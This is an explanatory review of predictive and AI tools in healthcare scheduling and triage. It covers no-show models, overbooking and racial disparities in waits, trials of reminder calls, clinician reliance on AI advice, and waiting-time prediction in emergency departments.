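# Reliability of AI patient scheduling and treatment recommendations: failures, oversight and clinician acceptance

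## How software places patients in queues and suggests treatments

Hospitals and clinics use software to help decide who gets which appointment, how urgent a patient's condition is and what treatment to offer. Some programs apply rules that clinicians wrote by hand. Others are predictive models, which estimate the chance of an event from patterns in past patient records. The newest are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, read notes and write recommendations in ordinary language. By 2024 most US hospitals ran predictive models inside their electronic health records, and 31.5% also had generative AI there, according to a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The software usually gives the clinician or booking clerk a recommendation, which is a proposed action for one patient, such as a slot, a place in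 a queue or a drug dose. A person may accept or refuse it.

### Four uses

In appointment booking, a model estimates the risk that a patient will be a no-show, meaning that they miss a booked appointment without cancelling in time. Useful predictors are earlier no-shows, a long gap between booking and visit, distance, age and type of insurance. Staff can use the estimate to decide whom to phone. They can also overbook, which means booking more patients than there are slots because they expect some not to come. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, reviewed fifteen years of such models and found no evidence that prediction alone changes attendance, though no-shows did fall in trials that tied the prediction to phone calls or text messages.

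Waiting-time estimates inform patients and help managers assign staff. In *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) used data from 173,856 visits to predict which emergency patients of moderate urgency would wait 30 minutes or more. In *Predicting Waiting Times for Medical Tasks in a Pediatric Hospital*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025) predicted the wait for laboratory tests and scans at a Beijing children's hospital from two variables describing the queue and four describing the time. A sick patient who sees a long wait on the screen may go home, even though the estimate recommends no action.

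Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom staff see first. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. A nurse assigns the level from vital signs, the patient's complaint and an estimate of how many tests and treatments the patient will need. In February 2023, UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts introduced KATE, software that checks the nurse's choice. It combines what the nurse enters with the patient's history and shows an alert when another level may fit better (*Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, Becker's Hospital Review).

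Treatment recommendations come from three different technologies: hand-written rules, learned policies and LLMs. A hand-written rule states a condition and an action, such as halving the dose if kidney function falls below a set value. Anyone can read and check it, but it covers only the situations its writers foresaw. A learned policy comes from an algorithm that searches thousands of past treatments and outcomes for the choice that seemed to work best for patients in a similar state. Its weakness is that the records show how each patient fared on the treatment given, but not how they would have fared on another. An LLM has no fixed list of inputs or outputs, so it can take account of a remark in a nurse's note that no rule mentions, but it can also change its advice because someone phrased the note differently. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (2026) recommends different checks for different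 kinds of model: the accuracy of the probabilities for models that predict outcomes, the estimated treatment effects for models of individual benefit, and the value and safety of the whole course of action for learned policies.

### From the record to the estimate

All four uses start with recorded data and a prediction. When the software also gives advice, a rule turns the prediction into a recommendation, a clinician responds to it, and the patient does well or badly. Suppose a 62-year-old woman who injects insulin comes to an emergency department tired and shaky. Her blood sugar is dangerously low, but nobody has measured it yet. Nurses misjudge such cases fairly often. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Many patients whom nurses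 had placed at level 3 later needed a drug that marked them as level 2, which is more urgent. The most common of these drugs was concentrated dextrose, which treats very low blood sugar. About half of the patients who got it were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar.

A triage program can use only what is in the patient's record. This woman's record lists a vague complaint and normal vital signs but no glucose reading, and if her medication list is out of date, the record does not show her insulin either.

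The older records used to build the model matter just as much, because they supply the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Suppose that of 1,000 appointments, patients miss 230 without notice and cancel another 50 on the day. The no-show rate is 23% if the label covers only missed appointments and 28% if it includes same-day cancellations, and models trained on the two labels will pick out slightly different patients. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of a no-show model from Epic, a large vendor of health records, at 12 Texas clinics. Under their main definition of a no-show, using the model to choose whom to contact did modestly better than contacting everyone or no one at some cut-offs between 20% and 30% risk. That advantage disappeared when they used the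 definition Epic adopted for the model's second version.

Often the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Developers of a triage model want to identify patients who need urgent care, but may use admission to intensive care as the label. If 100 patients needed urgent care, and 60 went to intensive care while staff treated the other 40 on the spot, the proxy marks those 40 as not urgent, including the woman with low blood sugar, who may recover within minutes of an injection and go home.

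Training data can also be flawed if they include information recorded after the point when the model will be used. If the training records include an order for dextrose that a doctor entered an hour after triage, the model will perform very well on those records but fail at triage, when no such order exists yet. Flagel warns of the same problem in models that use patients' replies to reminders.

The model uses such data to produce a probability, say a 12% chance that the woman will need critical care. Researchers judge these predictions mainly by their AUC and calibration. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is chance. For example, ten patients who became critically ill and ten who did not can be paired in 100 ways, and if the patient who became critically ill has the higher score in 87 of those pairs,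 the AUC is 0.87. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12% will need critical care.

A model can rank patients well but estimate their risk badly, or the reverse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 doesn't change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. But a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then appear safe. The Epic model had nearly the opposite problem. Its average prediction matched the actual no-show rate of 23% almost exactly, but its AUC was only 0.58, and Agovi and colleagues found that its estimates were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

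### From the estimate to the alert

To turn a risk estimate such as 12% into advice, someone must set a threshold above which the program recommends action. This is a medical choice because it determines how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Recommending advanced surgery at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated correctly. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. In triage, the woman with low blood sugar triggers an alert at a threshold of 10% but not at 15%.

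Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the rule or nurse identifies. As a human benchmark, Sax and colleagues report that nurses using the ESI had a sensitivity of 66% for critical illness, so they missed 34 of every 100 critically ill patients. The same nurses under-triaged only 3.3% of visits, meaning that they assigned a lower urgency than the condition warranted. The second figure is much lower because it is a share of all visits, including those for minor injuries. A vendor's under-triage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which patients it counts.

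Rare outcomes cause a different difficulty, which a high AUC conceals. Alananzeh and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, built well-calibrated models for a US joint-replacement clinic, the best of them with an AUC of 0.81. Roughly 7% of patients there missed their appointments, a rate that follows from the paper's error scores. When the researchers flagged the riskiest fifth of appointments, the model caught 61% of the no-shows and correctly left 82% of the other appointments unflagged. For 1,000 appointments the arithmetic runs as follows:

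| | No-show | Not a no-show | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 167 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 763 | 790 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Four in five flags are false alarms, and the proportion rises as the event becomes rarer. In the hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, about 1.3% of emergency patients went to intensive care. In 10,000 visits, a triage model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would flag 79 of the 130 patients bound for intensive care and nearly 1,800 others, so 96% of its flags would be false alarms. Its AUC could still be 0.81, because the AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of patients and doesn't depend on how many there are of each kind.

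Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on the action they trigger. A needless reminder call takes a minute, but a needless double booking puts two patients in one slot, and an emergency nurse who sees twenty false alerts for each true one will start to dismiss them. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874, but they decline to conclude from it that AI triage is better at the thresholds clinicians would use. Using assumed thresholds and event rates, they project that AI assistance would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical cases per 10,000 visits and add 45 to 120 false alarms.

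### The clinician's response

The nurse who sees the alert can follow the system's recommendation or override it by doing something else. The recommendation may be right or wrong, so there are four possible cases. In the table, two imaginary nurses each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Advice | Response | Name of the case | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Appropriate acceptance | 80 | 64 |
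| Right | Overridden | Under-reliance | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong | Followed | Over-reliance | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong | Overridden | Appropriate override | 20 | 4 |

Both nurses accept 80% of the advice, but Nurse A makes no mistakes and Nurse B makes 32, because Nurse B follows right and wrong advice at the same rate. The acceptance rate is the easiest figure for a hospital to pull from its computer logs, but it doesn't show this difference. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires knowing which advice was right.

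The four cases don't show what the clinician would have decided without the advice. A nurse who had already settled on level 2 before seeing an alert for level 2 did not rely on the alert. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 asked participants for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count only the cases in which the person and the software initially disagreed. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025) used this method with dermatologists. When the doctors were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, about 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases, about 86%. These dermatologists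 relied on the AI too little, but other clinicians show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

Researchers know the correct answer in an experiment but often do not on a ward, especially for treatments, because nobody sees what the other drug would have done. Clinicians may also override advice for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a patient's refusal or a lack of beds.

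### Accuracy and benefit

An accurate model can fail to help because its users do not act on its output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a Danish system that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than human dispatchers did, and detected them sooner. Researchers then tested it on live calls in a randomised trial, published in 2021. The software again detected more arrests than the dispatchers, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt suggests distrust, poor training and too many false alerts as reasons, but nobody has studied which of these was responsible.

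Patients can also be worse off when everyone follows an accurate model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) imagines a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, then treats only patients with a good forecast, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

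The usual checks would miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that under the old policy 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones live six months, which gives the model an AUC of 0.65. Without radiotherapy, only 25 of the second group live that long. Fifteen more people have died, but the AUC has risen to 0.73 because the survival gap between the groups has widened in the direction the model predicted. Conversely, if staff save the patients a model flags, its measured accuracy falls because its predictions stop coming true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, that good performance on historical data does not guarantee that the resulting policy will benefit anyone.

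Methods of studying these systems differ in how many of the steps from prediction to patient outcome they cover. Researchers use mathematical models and simulations to work out what follows from assumptions. These can show, for instance, how overbooking lengthens waits if patients miss appointments independently of one another, but not whether patients actually behave that way. Tests on past records measure predictions and thresholds, but not how clinicians respond or whether outcomes change. Running a system in silent mode, on live patients without showing staff its output, also checks whether the data arrive complete and on time. In an audit with altered records, researchers change one detail, such as the patient's race, and see whether the recommendation changes. This shows whether that detail affects the software's output, but not how many real patients are affected.

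In experiments, researchers can deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it, but the cases are written and no patient is at risk. Many experiments use lay people instead of clinicians, including 20 of the 22 experiments on reliance that Raees and Papangelis examined. Interviews and surveys collect the reasons people give for their decisions, but what people say can differ from what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants expressed less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Reports of failures after deployment show that a fault can occur in real use, but seldom how often, because unnoticed errors are not counted.

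Only trials in working clinics can cover the whole chain from the software's output to the patient's outcome, and only if they measure patient outcomes as well as what staff click. If a trial randomly assigns the software to patients or wards, a difference in outcomes is probably due to the software. In a before-and-after comparison, other changes could more easily explain the difference. If no-shows fall in the year a clinic installs a model, the cause may be the model, the phone calls introduced with it, or a new bus route.

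## No-show predictions and overbooking: models, simulations and trials

Clinics can use the same no-show prediction to target reminder calls, which help patients attend, or to overbook, which protects the clinic's time but makes patients wait longer when everyone turns up.

### The cost of a schedule

Scheduling software usually searches for the timetable with the lowest expected cost, where

cost = a × patients' waiting time + b × staff overtime + c × staff idle time

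The clinic chooses the weights a, b and c. If it sets a at 1 and b at 2, a minute of overtime counts as much as two minutes in the waiting room. The no-show model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and the software uses those estimates to calculate the expected minutes of each kind.

Take a clinic with three 15-minute slots and four patients. Two belong to group A, whose members attend with probability 0.9, and two to group B, whose members attend with probability 0.6. On average three of the four will come, so the clinic books two patients into the last slot. If both come, one of them waits 15 minutes and the staff stay 15 minutes late. Two A patients both come with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the expected wait 0.81 × 15 = 12.2 minutes. For two B patients the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the expected wait is 5.4 minutes. Staff are idle whenever nobody comes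 for a slot. With all three weights set to 1, the expected minutes are:

| Patients sharing the last slot | Waiting | Overtime | Idle time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 36.5 |
| One A, one B | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 24.3 |
| Two B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 16.2 |

(The three columns agree only because expected attendance exactly fills the session and the patient who waits is also the one who keeps the staff late.)

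The optimal schedule double-books the two B patients, so only they wait, even though the formula doesn't include group and gives a minute of anyone's time the same weight. If the double-booked slot came earlier in the session, the patient booked after it would often wait too.

The calculation assumes that patients miss appointments independently. If the two B patients depend on the same bus and always come or stay away together, both attend 60% of the time instead of 36%, and the expected wait rises from 5.4 to 9 minutes.

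### Longer waits for Black patients

In the United States, recorded attendance differs by race. *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics* analyzed about 71,000 bookings from 2013 to 2018 and found that the odds of a no-show were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. If White patients missed 15 of every 100 visits, Black patients would miss about 21.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) calculated how predictive overbooking affects patients' waits when there is such a difference. According to Jercich, in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*, their data covered about 40,000 appointments at a large specialty clinic on the US East Coast. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black. Under the scheduling methods then considered the best, Black patients would have waited about 30% longer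 than the others. The researchers calculated this by applying the methods to the clinic's data, not by measuring waits at the clinic. Press reports blurred the distinction. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023), for example, reported that an algorithm in use at the clinic "forced" the longer waits.

Deleting race from the model does not solve the problem, because the scheduler acts on predicted attendance and many other variables predict attendance. In the example above, software that had never seen the letters A and B could still reach 0.9 and 0.6 from each patient's past visits. Removing postcode, marital status and employment as well leaves the history of missed appointments, which also differs by race. The researchers compared several remedies with the standard method:

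| Remedy | Remaining gap in waits | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard method) | About 30% | None |
| Give every patient the same chance of attending | None | 14% |
| Remove socio-economic variables | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individual expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

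The last row is what Samorani and colleagues call the race-aware objective. It uses the same predictions but replaces the first term of the formula, everyone's waiting time, with the waiting time of the racial group that would wait longest. The software can lower that term only by shifting some of that group's waiting to other patients.

In the four-patient example, this means pairing one A patient with one B patient. If a coin toss decides who goes in first when both come, patients in each group wait 2.0 minutes on average. Under the lowest-cost schedule, A patients wait 0 minutes and B patients wait an average of 2.7. Pairing them raises the total cost by half, from 16.2 to 24.3, so this schedule is optimal under the new objective only if the clinic weights waiting heavily.

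The loss at the real clinic was only 1%, probably because real groups overlap in how likely they are to attend. Many white patients also miss appointments. If some A patients had a 0.6 chance of attending, the clinic could double-book two of them on some days and two B patients on others without any extra loss. The 1% therefore applies to one clinic's mix of patients, and the loss from equal waits would be larger where race and attendance are more closely correlated.

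### Do longer waits cause more missed visits?

The disparity may also reinforce itself. Samorani suggests in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that a bad wait may make patients less engaged and so raise no-shows further. A patient with a high predicted risk would be put in an overbooked slot, and the long wait would discourage them from coming next time. The missed visit would then raise their predicted risk again.

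The calculations above support the link between high predicted risk and long waits. A missed visit then raises a patient's score in most models because past no-shows are among their inputs. But it is only a conjecture that a long wait makes the same patient more likely to miss the next visit. Samorani writes that this "may" happen, and the overbooking trials described below did not test it. A clinic could test this by randomly assigning patients of similar risk to ordinary or double-booked slots, then comparing how many keep their next appointment.

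If the effect exists, the usual accuracy checks would not reveal it. Suppose long waits reduce B patients' attendance from 0.6 to 0.55. A model retrained on the new records would predict 0.55 and be correct. The expected wait from double-booking two B patients would fall from 5.4 to 4.5 minutes, so the formula would favour double-booking them even more.

### Schedulers of 2026

Newer scheduling methods are more elaborate, but researchers still test them on computers. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) trains a program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out decisions in a simulation and learns which ones earn rewards. For each simulated request, the program books the patient alone, double-books or refuses. It earns rewards for using slots well, avoiding cases in which both double-booked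 patients come, and keeping expected attendance close to one patient per slot.

Two B patients again fit these goals better than two A patients. The chance that both attend is 36% instead of 81%, and expected attendance is 1.2 patients instead of 1.8. The simulation cannot show whether they would wait longer, because it ends when patients arrive. It also draws each patient's attendance from the predicted probability, so simulated patients attend, on average, exactly as often as predicted. Real patients may not. The Epic model tested in Texas overestimated the no-show risk of its high-risk patients, so a scheduler that relied on those estimates would double-book too often.

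*A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for scheduling follow-up CT scans at an Italian hospital so that patients come close to their recommended dates and radiologists share the work of reading the scans evenly. The method reduces the heaviest workload as far as possible, then the next heaviest, and so on. Like the race-aware objective, it puts the worst-off first, but here the worst-off are radiologists, and the researchers do not compare groups of patients. They found that moving scans by only one or two days was enough to even out the workload substantially.

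That result comes from past records, which showed how long the assigned radiologist took over each scan but not how long a colleague would have taken. The researchers filled in the missing times by drawing at random from similar past cases. They judged each prediction model by how much worse its schedule was than one made with the true durations. The model with the smallest prediction errors did not give the best schedules, so a hospital that chooses scheduling software by prediction accuracy alone may buy the wrong product. No patient received an appointment from either of these 2026 systems.

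### Overbooking in working clinics

Forecasts of the benefits of overbooking are generous, but trial results are less clear. *Preventing Patient Absenteeism* projected that predictive overbooking could raise the use of a clinic's capacity from 62% to 97%, with little overflow. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2022) searched for controlled trials up to July 2022 and found three of overbooking, one of them not randomised. These trials measured different outcomes and had serious weaknesses, and the reviewers rated the certainty of any effect on attendance as very low.

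The trials found some drawbacks to overbooking. At a US endoscopy unit, clinics ran about half an hour longer on days with overbooking, and overtime cost $26 more per day. At an Italian MRI clinic, hourly revenue rose by 15%, but staff worked 10 minutes more overtime. Patients there also spent about 6 minutes longer in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. Staff at a dermatology clinic reportedly liked having fewer overbooking decisions to make, but nobody collected their views systematically.

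The MRI and endoscopy clinics distributed waiting differently. When the forecast showed enough spare time for another scan, the MRI clinic double-booked the day's appointment with the highest no-show risk, a practice that Samorani and colleagues criticise. The endoscopy unit instead offered other patients a "fast track" appointment within two weeks, when the usual delay was over 30 days. Patients who accepted agreed that they would have no fixed time within the half-day and might wait a long while, in exchange for the earlier date. The odds of accepting were about twice as high for African American patients as for white patients. This is the only equity finding the reviewers report for overbooking, and it doesn't show who waited.

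### Helping patients attend

The same review found better evidence for using the prediction to contact patients. The table gives risk ratios, the no-show rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 0.61 means a 39% lower no-show rate.

| Action for high-risk patients | Trials | Risk ratio | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 1 | 0.91 | High |
| Phone call | 3 | 0.61 (range 0.49 to 0.75) | Moderate |
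| Calls from a patient navigator | 1 | 0.55 | Moderate |

A patient navigator is a trained staff member who reminds patients about appointments and helps them with obstacles to attending. In the trial, at a US cancer centre, a navigator who spoke English and Spanish called the fifth of patients at highest risk of missing their visit, once a week before it and again the day before. The text message has the smallest effect partly because its trial tested a second text on top of a routine one, while two of the three phone trials compared calls with no intervention.

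A lower no-show rate doesn't always mean that more patients attend. In *Targeted reminder phone calls to patients at high risk of no-show* (2016), one of the phone trials, the no-show rate was 22.8% among patients assigned to a call from a coordinator and 29.2% among the rest, but the share who arrived did not differ significantly. Patients who cancel after a reminder don't count as no-shows, but they still haven't seen a doctor. The clinic benefits if it can refill their slots.

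MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, used predicted no-show risk to decide which patients its schedulers should phone. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) describes the randomised trial, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran from January to September 2022. Schedulers phoned a random selection of adult internal medicine patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%, and offered transport or a remote visit to those who had trouble coming. The university reports that no-show rates were 36% lower among Black patients who received calls than among those who did not. The model did not use race as an input. The 36% figure is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because it covers only one subgroup and the press statement gives no underlying rates.

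*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger trial that found a smaller effect in the same direction. The trial randomised 59,994 patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia over four weeks in 2024. All received text reminders, and half were also assigned to automated calls. According to the trial's registration on Syfrah, the calls went only to patients who had not confirmed after two texts. No-shows fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, and completed appointments rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, with the largest rise among Black patients. That is about one no-show avoided for every 59 patients assigned to the calls, which is worthwhile given that the calls are automated. When the team had earlier asked 186 patients why they missed a visit, the most common answer, given by 22%, was that they did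 not know they had an appointment.

Penn used Epic's no-show model to select patients. The model's first version had ranked patients poorly in Texas, but at Penn a wrong prediction led only to an unnecessary call.

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial of phone calls to MRI patients at the University Hospital of Zurich, which found almost no difference in no-shows. The rate was 21.9% among 274 patients assigned to a call and 22.0% among 460 controls. Only 158 of the 274 answered. They missed fewer scans than the patients who didn't answer (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway. The trial was also small, and by a rough calculation its result is compatible with anything from six fewer to six more no-shows per 100 patients, a range that includes the effect found at Penn.

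The Zurich model's AUC had already fallen before the calls began, from 0.65 on past records to 0.61 during 13 months in silent mode. One of its strongest predictors was a missing reason for the appointment. Between 2015 and 2019, 13–15% of bookings had no reason recorded, but by the time of the trial only 5–6% did. The mix of scans had also changed, with many more of the prostate and fewer of the knee and spine.

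None of these trials shows that a clinic needs a model rather than simply contacting everyone. Oikonomidi and colleagues found no trial that compared targeted with untargeted reminders. The best indirect evidence comes from *Optimizing number and timing of appointment reminders* (2018), in which patients received one or two automated reminders. Among high-risk patients, 20.5% missed their visit after two reminders and 25.0% after a single reminder three days ahead. Among all patients, the figures were 4.4% and 5.8%. A second reminder therefore prevented about 45 no-shows per 1,000 high-risk patients but only 14 per 1,000 patients overall. A text message costs almost nothing, so a clinic may as well send it to everyone. Targeting matters much more for phone calls from a navigator who can make only 30 a day.

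The text messages worked about equally well across age, sex and race. The navigator's calls had a significant effect among English speakers and among white and African American patients, but not among speakers of other languages, Hispanic patients or Asian patients. Some of those groups may have been too small to show an effect.

### Whether the objective may use race

To equalise waits by race, the software must use each patient's race, and people disagree about whether it should. Supporters argue that Black patients more often face obstacles rooted in past discrimination, such as poor transport, so a schedule that gives them the worst slots penalises them a second time. The researchers, quoted by Jercich, call it "fundamentally unethical to punish black patients" for a lower predicted attendance. They also argue that the methods that ignored race either left a racial gap in waits or cost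 more.

Other uses of race in formulas are a reason for caution. Starr (2023) describes how the National Football League's 2015 concussion settlement applied "race-norming" to former players' cognitive tests, comparing each player with the normal range for his own racial group. Black players' average scores were lower, so a score that counted as impairment in a white player counted as normal in a Black player, who needed more serious impairment to qualify.

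Race-norming in the football case treated a group's lower average as normal, which made it harder for members of that group to qualify for help. The race-aware scheduling objective also uses race and accepts a group's lower predicted attendance, but it treats the resulting longer wait as a harm to reduce. It would shorten waits for whichever group was due to wait longest, including white patients. The football case is therefore a poor argument against this objective, but a good reason to check who gains and who loses before adopting any formula that uses race.

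A stronger objection is that the mixed schedule may be unfair to individual A patients. In the four-patient example, they attend nine times out of ten, yet they wait so that the two groups' average waits are equal. Supporters can reply that B patients who turn up have also kept their appointments, and that under the standard schedule they wait because of a forecast that turned out wrong. On that view, no one deserves the long wait, and the remaining question is how to share it.

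Anyone who accepts that reply but doesn't want software to use race can instead minimise the wait of the worst-off individual. At the East Coast clinic, this left an 8% gap and lowered schedule quality by 4%, whereas using race left no significant gap and lowered quality by 1%. The choice depends on whether a clinic cares more about closing the remaining gap or keeping race out of the formula.

The law may determine whether some clinics can use protected characteristics. Samorani, a researcher, told Healthcare Brew in 2023 that their use, which is regulated in lending and hiring, was "quite unregulated" in US health care. A clinic would need current legal advice before relying on that remark.

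Clinics can also make fewer patients wait without their agreement. MetroHealth's calls did not require race as an input, and the endoscopy unit let patients choose an uncertain wait in return for an earlier date. But at Penn, 9.6% of high-risk patients missed their visit even when calls were added to text reminders, so a clinic that wants full sessions must still decide whose slots to double-book.

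## Tests on past records: predicting waiting times and urgency

Emergency departments can't schedule when patients arrive, so software can only estimate how long each patient will wait and how urgent each case is. Researchers mostly test these estimates on past records, building a model on some visits and comparing its predictions for other visits with what happened.

### Why waits are hard to predict

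Sicker patients are seen first, so a patient's wait depends partly on who arrives later. Someone with a sprained ankle can be next in line at 2:00 and fourth at 2:15. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (2020) therefore predicts waits only for less urgent patients and updates each estimate while the patient waits.

Queueing theory gives the size of this effect in a simple case. Imagine one doctor and two classes of patient, who arrive at random. The doctor always takes a waiting urgent patient before a non-urgent one, but never breaks off a treatment. The mean wait for class k is then

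W_k = W0 / ((1 − s_(k−1))(1 − s_k))

Here s_k is the load from classes 1 to k (the share of the doctor's time those patients take up), and s_0 is zero. W0 is the average time a new arrival would wait for the doctor to finish the treatment in progress, counting the wait as zero when the doctor is free.

Suppose treatments last 20 minutes on average and vary exponentially, so that most are short and a few are very long. Urgent patients take up 0.30 of the doctor's time and non-urgent patients 0.60. The doctor is busy 90% of the time, and an exponential treatment has on average another 20 minutes to run whenever someone arrives, so W0 is 0.9 × 20 = 18 minutes. Urgent patients wait 18 / 0.70, or about 26 minutes. Non-urgent patients wait 18 / (0.70 × 0.10), or about 257. The right-hand column repeats the sum with a slightly higher urgent load:

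| | Urgent load 0.30 | Urgent load 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's spare time | 10% | 5% |
| Mean urgent wait | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Mean non-urgent wait | 257 minutes | 585 minutes |

The difference between the columns is three or four extra urgent patients a day, on top of about 22. A forecaster who overlooked them would be out by 3 minutes for urgent patients and by more than five hours for everyone else. (These are long-run averages. A real department's load rises and falls within the day, and managers call in help long before the mean wait reaches ten hours.)

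The formula also shows how much of the wait depends on information unavailable to a model at triage. Of the 257 minutes, 180 are spent on patients who were already there when the non-urgent patient arrived. The other 77 are spent on urgent patients who came later and so do not appear in any record of the waiting room at triage.

Waiting times in real departments do not always follow the formula. Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues (2025) used records from a hospital in the southeastern United States in *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*. Patients there at ESI levels 1 and 2 waited 63 minutes on average, those at level 3 waited 107, and those at levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, waited 56. Many hospitals send minor cases to a separate fast track with its own staff, which would explain the short waits at levels 4 and 5.

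Capacity also changes, often in ways the data don't show. Ten people in the waiting room would probably wait longer with two doctors on shift than with four. The availability of beds elsewhere in the hospital matters as much. At the hospital Vural and colleagues studied, an average of 47 patients were "boarding" in the emergency department (admitted, but waiting for a free ward bed), compared with 18 in the waiting room.

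Some waits are never fully recorded because the patient gives up and goes home. If 60 of 100 patients face a one-hour wait, 40 face a four-hour wait, and half of the second group leave, the true average is 132 minutes, but the average among patients whom a doctor saw is 105. A model trained on those records will underestimate waits, and the error is largest on the worst days, when the most patients leave. If someone left after two hours, the record still shows that the wait was at least that long. Statistical methods for incomplete durations can use this information, but many waiting-time studies exclude these patients.

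### Means and ranges

Most waiting times are fairly short, but a few last most of a day, so the mean describes few patients well. If the doctor in the example saw everyone in order of arrival, the mean wait would be 180 minutes, but half of the patients would wait less than 118 minutes and one in ten would wait more than 439. A screen showing "3 hours" would be too high for nearly two-thirds of patients and far too low for those who wait longest.

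A predicted range conveys uncertainty better than a single predicted time. Quantile regression trains a model to predict a chosen point in the distribution, such as the wait that nine in ten similar patients will not exceed. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, 2026) discusses another method, conformal prediction, in connection with ambulance travel times. The developer sets aside past cases that were not used to train the model, records how far off each prediction was, and finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of them. Adding that margin to each new prediction gives a range that will contain the true time in about 90% of cases, whatever the shape of the distribution.

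That guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and only on average over all cases. For example, the range might contain the true wait 97% of the time on quiet mornings and 70% on crowded evenings, when people most want to know. The range is still useful, because a patient who sees an estimate of one to five hours can arrange for a neighbour to collect the children.

### Predicted and actual waits

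*Emergency medicine patient wait time multivariable prediction models* (Walker, Jiarpakdee and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these tests, which covers 1.9 million visits to twelve Australian emergency departments. The team built its models on visits from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on visits from 2019. Patients, paramedics and administrators had told the team that a prediction should fall within 30 minutes of the actual wait. Between 40% and 63% of predictions did, depending on the hospital. The best method's median error ranged from 23 to 44 minutes across the departments, nearly as long as the median wait, which ranged from 24 to 54 minutes.

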